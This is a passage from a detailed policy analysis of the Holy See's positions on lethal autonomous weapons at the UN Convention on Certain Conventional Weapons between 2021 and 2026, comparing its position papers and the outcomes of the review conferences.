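Any of the treaty's supporters, including the Holy See, could have blocked the text. But an objection would have left the expert group without a mandate, which the states that opposed a treaty could accept more easily than those that wanted one. Austria came closest to saying that the compromise was not worth making. Its delegate found the logic of "something being better than nothing" unconvincing on so urgent an issue and warned that such a broad mandate could lead to endless discussion, but Austria did not block the text.

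### Was it a failure?

The United States denied that the conference had failed. Its delegate said that disappointment is not the same as failure, and that the essence of multilateralism is to recognise differences and "stay committed to keep working until we can achieve consensus". Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) was more positive. Its *Disarmament blog* (2022) listed the conference among the highlights of late 2021 and described the new mandate as a shift from discussing principles to considering proposals and working out possible measures. It challenged "all sides of the debate to put their ideas on the table".

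Campaigners had expected this defence. During the conference, the British group Article 36 predicted in *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations* that the parties would agree on an unambitious mandate. It argued that most states would have rejected such a mandate in the expert group, but that after that group's collapse diplomats could present it as a rescue.

The British and American view has some merit. The CCW is one of the few places where Russia, the United States, India and Israel discuss these weapons with governments that want to ban them, and a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons. But a government that would prefer no agreement gives up nothing by promising to keep talking until everyone agrees. The talks were in their eighth year, and the expert group had just failed to turn the common ground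 it had found into recommendations.

States that did not support a treaty also complained. Sixteen states said in a joint statement that those who use a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom". Ten of them, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, were not on Human Rights Watch's list of countries that had called for new law. Bruun dates the statement to the expert group's last day, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* records that Switzerland delivered it at the close of the conference on 17 December. The later date is more likely, because the copy Bruun links to also has 17 December in its file name.

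Campaigners blamed a small group of military powers, though not always the same ones. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible, while The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States first. Human Rights Watch concluded that supporters of a treaty should negotiate outside the CCW, as governments had done for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said at the close that they were open to another forum. Klare notes that one possibility was the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority. The Holy See has no vote there, so it would have less formal power than in the CCW.

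### Putzer's two speeches

Putzer spoke first in the general debate, on Tuesday 14 December. Zengarini reports that he called it "scandalous" that military spending kept rising during a pandemic, diverting resources from fighting poverty and from education and health. He accepted that states have a right to defend themselves but objected to the "false logic" of linking national security to accumulating weapons, arguing that no country's security can be separated from that of others.

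Autonomous weapons were a small part of this speech. Putzer asked more states to join the protocol on explosive remnants of war, raised the use of explosive weapons in populated areas, and supported a legal review of the protocol on incendiary weapons. He turned to new weapons only towards the end, and his list included lasers, anti-satellite weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence.

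The Holy See also got little of what it wanted on incendiary weapons. About twenty countries wanted the parties to set aside time to examine the protocol, and Ireland proposed informal consultations. Russia and Cuba blocked the idea, according to Human Rights Watch, although the conference condemned any use of incendiary weapons against civilians.

Putzer devoted a second speech to autonomous weapons, setting out the three conditions for human supervision and repeating the call for negotiations and a moratorium. Zengarini dates it to Wednesday 15 December, but Putzer probably gave it on Tuesday, the same day as the first. Reaching Critical Will lists the Holy See twice on Tuesday, the second time as the first delegation to speak in the committee on autonomous weapons, and not at all on Wednesday. Wednesday's listed speeches were all in the other committee, and Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report,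 Vol. 9, No. 11*, adds that the committee on autonomous weapons was due to resume on Thursday. The list seems reliable, since its order of speakers for Monday afternoon matches the recording log in the UN Office at Geneva's *6th Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2021) name for name. Wednesday may be the day Vatican News published the report.

If the earlier date is right, Putzer opened the committee's debate two days before the compromise text appeared, and asked for negotiations while the parties could still, in theory, have agreed to them.

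Zengarini reports that the Holy See regretted the expert group's "minimal progress" towards negotiations and that Putzer again called an international framework urgent. Zengarini blames the slow progress on resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, but does not attribute that charge to Putzer, whose quoted words do not criticise any particular government.

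The Holy See does not appear to have commented publicly on the conference's decision. Its working paper is officially dated 20 December, but that is almost certainly when the UN processed it, because UNODA gives the same date for the papers that China and the International Committee of the Red Cross submitted to the conference. The date is therefore not evidence that the paper was a reaction to the decision.

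Reaching Critical Will lists no Holy See speech among the concluding remarks of 17 December. The list leaves out negotiations over the text, so a Holy See diplomat may have spoken during them. Little can be inferred from the lack of a closing speech, because only 33 states spoke at the close or had another delegation speak for them, and most of the treaty supporters listed by Human Rights Watch were not among them.

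## What did the mission say under Nwachukwu, and what has become of its demands?

Archbishop Nwachukwu inherited requests that the CCW's parties had just declined, and he had little more than a year to press them. He made his best-documented statement on autonomous weapons on 6 March 2023, nine days before the Vatican announced his transfer to Rome.

### A thin record for 2022

The expert group met in March and July 2022, and the CCW's parties held their annual meeting from 16 to 18 November. It is hard to establish what the mission said at any of these meetings, although Tomasi (2014), in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, had asked the CCW to preserve "an official trace" of the statements and debates on autonomous weapons. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales cites Nwachukwu on biological weapons on 29 November 2022 and on threats in outer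 space on 3 February 2023, but cites nothing from the CCW in 2022. That does not prove the mission was silent, because the bishops were choosing quotations for a teaching document. Nwachukwu had also only just arrived when the March session took place.

Speeches by the Holy See's mission in New York, a separate office then headed by Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, do not fill the gap. Caccia addressed a General Assembly committee on conventional weapons on 24 October 2022 and began with the illicit trade in small arms (*Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*, 2022).

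The expert group achieved little in 2022. It did not move to negotiations, and the parties settled at their November meeting how its work would continue (United Nations, *Final report*, 2023). The following March, Acheson (2023) complained in *Taking on the War-Builders* that the group could not even agree on reports setting out what most states thought.

The Holy See had more success that autumn outside the CCW. On 18 November 2022 governments adopted a political declaration on protecting civilians from explosive weapons in populated areas. The English and Welsh bishops describe the Holy See as an important actor in the negotiations. Msgr. Julien Kaboré, chargé d'affaires at the papal embassy in Ireland, led its delegation at the adoption. Eight years earlier, Tomasi had asked the CCW to put the subject on its agenda. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take some encouragement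 from this progress in another forum, although it produced a declaration rather than a treaty.

### "Playgrounds" for testing weapons

Nwachukwu addressed the expert group on the first day of its 6–10 March 2023 session. The English and Welsh bishops quote his warning that conflicts "are becoming 'playgrounds' for the testing of more and more sophisticated weapons". He cited in particular the wider use of armed drones, "including kamikaze and swarm drones". The bishops do not quote any request he made to the group. He probably repeated the call for a treaty and a moratorium, since the mission requested both before and after his term.

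Part of the warning was more than eight years old. In November 2014 Tomasi told the CCW, "We are witnessing a certain proliferation of this technology and a growing use". In 2023 Nwachukwu told the expert group that "we are witnessing the proliferation and a growing use of such technologies". Both men went on to say "in various conflicts". The match is too close to be a coincidence, so whoever drafted the 2023 statement probably worked from the older text. The mission had also raised kamikaze drones and swarms before, in August 2021. Only the claim about testing is new in the passage the bishops quote.

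Nwachukwu also applied the sentence to a different subject. Tomasi was talking about armed drones, which he treated as a separate problem from autonomous weapons, and he insisted that a mandate on autonomous weapons did not excuse the CCW from discussing drones as well. Nwachukwu used the sentence in a debate about autonomous weapons, with drones as his main example. This made the danger more vivid, but it blurred the distinction between drones and autonomous weapons, which matters for a treaty because a person may choose the target of a kamikaze drone and steer it all the way there.

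A speech he gave three days earlier also suggests that he was restating established policy. In *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu*, Nwachukwu (2023) told the UN Human Rights Council that nations will find security in "a renewed sense of mutual trust and cooperation", not in possessing weapons. He called for "integral disarmament", admitted that talk of disarmament might seem paradoxical during the war in Ukraine, and cited Pope Francis in support of nearly every point. He did not mention autonomous weapons. There is little basis for crediting him with his own policy on them, but it would be wrong to conclude that he did not believe what he said.

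The bishops support the claim about testing with a UN panel's March 2021 report on the war in Libya, according to which autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator. This is evidence that someone had fielded weapons with that capability, but it does not establish that one of them chose and attacked a person without an operator's involvement.

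If Nwachukwu was right, rules became more urgent but also harder to secure. The Holy See had long argued for acting before armies came to depend on the weapons. In 2021, governments could have observed a moratorium mostly by holding off, but once armies were trying out such systems in combat, some would have had to give up weapons in the middle of a war.

Testing can also change what governments regard as normal. Acheson quotes researchers at the University of Southern Denmark's AutoNorms project, who warned that "a certain norm of diminished human control risks spreading silently" as armies add AI to more weapons. On this view, military practice could settle how much human control is acceptable before diplomats do.

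### The expert group in March and May 2023

Acheson's account of the March session does not mention the Holy See, but it describes the arguments the Holy See's diplomats had to contend with. France wanted to ban only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The campaign group Article 36 called this "fantastical", because people always develop and deploy a weapon, so the ban would cover hardly anything. Russia would prohibit only weapons that could never comply with humanitarian law, and pointed out that many highly autonomous weapons were already in service. Israel argued that humanitarian law does not require human control, since it does not prescribe how states must comply.

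Palestine gave the best reply to the view that existing law is enough. It observed that nearly every delegation agreed that these weapons should be predictable and that people should be able to explain and trace what they do. None of those requirements is written into humanitarian law, because the states that drafted it did not have to think about autonomy. Palestine then asked the delegates to imagine that they did not know which country they represented, whether large or small, at war or at peace. This exercise is less one-sided than Palestine may have intended, because a delegate who might turn out to represent an invaded country would want limits on the invader's weapons but might also want every available means of defence.

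The United States asked states to "trust the process" and led a group proposing voluntary guidelines on applying humanitarian law. Canada supported the proposal, even though its government had a mandate to support a ban. Canada's delegation said guidelines did not rule out a later treaty, once states had agreed on definitions.

The group met again from 15 to 19 May, under the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, according to a draft report from the United Nations (2023). Nwachukwu had left by then. This time the group adopted a report with some substance, under which states must ensure that they meet their obligations under international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

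Reactions to the report differed. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, wrote that after negotiating the text late into Friday night, states were no closer to prohibiting or restricting the weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross describes the result as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits that could form the basis for new rules, though it would need more specific and practical regulations. The two judgments are compatible, since the report gave future negotiators an outline but placed no new obligation on any government.

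### Other speakers, the same demands

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took up much of what the Holy See had been asking for. He recommended concluding a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

Speaking at the UN in New York that September, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Holy See's foreign minister, called for talks on a legally binding agreement. He also endorsed an international AI organisation that would promote "the common good and integral human development", according to The Independent. The same words appear in the passage of the 2021 working paper that the English and Welsh bishops quote. Gallagher was taking the mission's proposal to a larger audience while governments and companies were suggesting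 various designs for a world AI body.

Nwachukwu's successor in Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, addressed the expert group twice in 2024. In March he emphasised ethical oversight and the need for people to stay in control of decisions (Merlo, 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*). In August he asked for a binding instrument and an immediate moratorium and, like Nwachukwu before him, regretted that armies often test new weapons in real battles (Catholic News Agency, 2024).

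The August statement cited the 2021 working paper. It also welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons held in Vienna that April as a sign of an "ever-growing 'conscience publique'", or public conscience, one of the two standards in the Martens Clause. Balestrero was offering evidence on the weakest point in the legal argument for a ban, which is whether the public clearly objects to these weapons on moral grounds. The conference is modest evidence of that, because people who attend a meeting about regulating autonomous weapons are more likely than most to favor regulation.

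The New York mission made similar appeals. In 2024 it supported a treaty by 2026 and asked states not to develop such weapons in the meantime. On 22 May 2025 it again "strongly" supported a binding instrument by 2026 "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Holy See, 2025). Taken literally, this wording would ban all such weapons, which is more than the Geneva mission requested a year and a half later.

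### The 2021 and 2026 papers compared

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In August, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, had described it as "the clearest path available" to negotiations and warned that the world was close to allowing "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV said that AI must be "disarmed" and urged the states going to Geneva to move towards a ban. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports both appeals.

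The Holy See again submitted a position paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. Three Catholic outlets describe it: Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* and, in Spanish, InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas que eligen* (2026). The paper is dated 19 November, a day before the conference was due to end, but as in 2021, that may only be the day the UN processed it.

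| | December 2021 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "adequate, meaningful, and consistent" supervision | "effective, self-aware and responsible" control |
| Treaty | Binding | Binding |
| What it should ban | No class of weapon singled out in the published accounts | Weapons that target people, or that can be expected to cause accidental casualties |
| Other autonomous weapons | Human supervision | Regulation |
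| Moratorium | On development and use | On development and use |
| AI organisation | To share knowledge for peaceful uses | To oversee the development of these systems, according to InfoVaticana |

The change of adjectives matters less than it may seem. The mission had already used "human control" in August 2021, and the new adjectives closely follow Pope Leo's call for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". "Informed" and "self-aware" may even both translate the Italian *consapevole*. The new terms describe the person in charge, while "consistent" described the weapon, which was never to depart from its commanders' purpose.

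The specific ban is an improvement. It would outlaw the swarm sent to hunt mortar crews in a city because the swarm's targets are people, and nobody would need to decide whether an officer's supervision was adequate. The mission had moved close to what the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021. The Holy See may have adopted this position before 2026, since Catholic Culture writes that it "reiterated" its call, although the word may refer only to the moratorium.

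The second half of the ban is much broader than the first. It covers weapons "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", which could describe nearly any explosive weapon used near a town. Humanitarian law accepts some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Read literally, the ban would hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than bombs dropped by pilots. That is defensible if one believes that nobody can properly answer for deaths a machine causes, but military powers would certainly resist it.

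A drone that recognises and attacks tanks does not fit clearly into either half. It does not select people as its targets, but the crew's deaths are hardly accidental. Negotiators would have to decide whether to ban or regulate such drones, which armies have strong reasons to want.

The Holy See's moral argument had changed little. It wrote that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See also held that applying the rules on distinction and proportionality requires human virtues that no machine can exercise. Like Putzer in 2021, it did not question a state's right to defend itself by force.

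Two other arguments depend less on what a machine can understand. Catholic World Report quotes the view that efforts to make and keep peace after a war "also depend on how hostilities are conducted". People who have lived under machines that hunt humans may find reconciliation harder, although there is little evidence on this yet. The Holy See also warned that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and "trigger a rapid and uncontrollable escalation", a practical danger that generals also have reason to fear. The proposed ban would do little to prevent this, because two automatic air defence systems could start such an escalation without either one targeting a person. Any protection would have to come from the rules on weapons that remain legal.

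The revived AI organisation may now have a different purpose. In 2021 the mission described a body for exchanging scientific information, which did not answer the objection that nobody could verify a treaty. If InfoVaticana is right that the organisation would now oversee the development of these weapons, the Holy See has at least begun to address that objection. Inspection would still be difficult because an army can retrain software built to recognise lorries to recognise people instead.

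The paper relies on the authority of *Magnifica humanitas*, the encyclical (a formal teaching letter) that Pope Leo published in May 2026, and repeats the encyclical's call to stop the technological arms race.

### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The conference overran and ended on Saturday 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. According to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries had wanted those rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the parties left the question open. Reuters reported that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, which disappointed human rights groups.

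The headline of the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) also includes the words "no firm commitment to rein them in". A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems fair, because in 2021 the parties had told the expert group only to consider proposals and work out "possible measures", and they have now given it rules to write and a deadline. Support for a treaty has also grown, from the 68 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in 2021 to about 100, although the two counts may not use the same method.

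The Holy See therefore has part of what it asked for in 2021. Experts are to draft rules, but the rules may be voluntary, and the 2026 deadline that its New York mission supported will pass without a treaty. The moratorium had no realistic chance once major arms producers had refused to commit even to binding rules. Armies can keep developing autonomous weapons and testing them in wars while the experts draft the rules, until late 2028 at the earliest.
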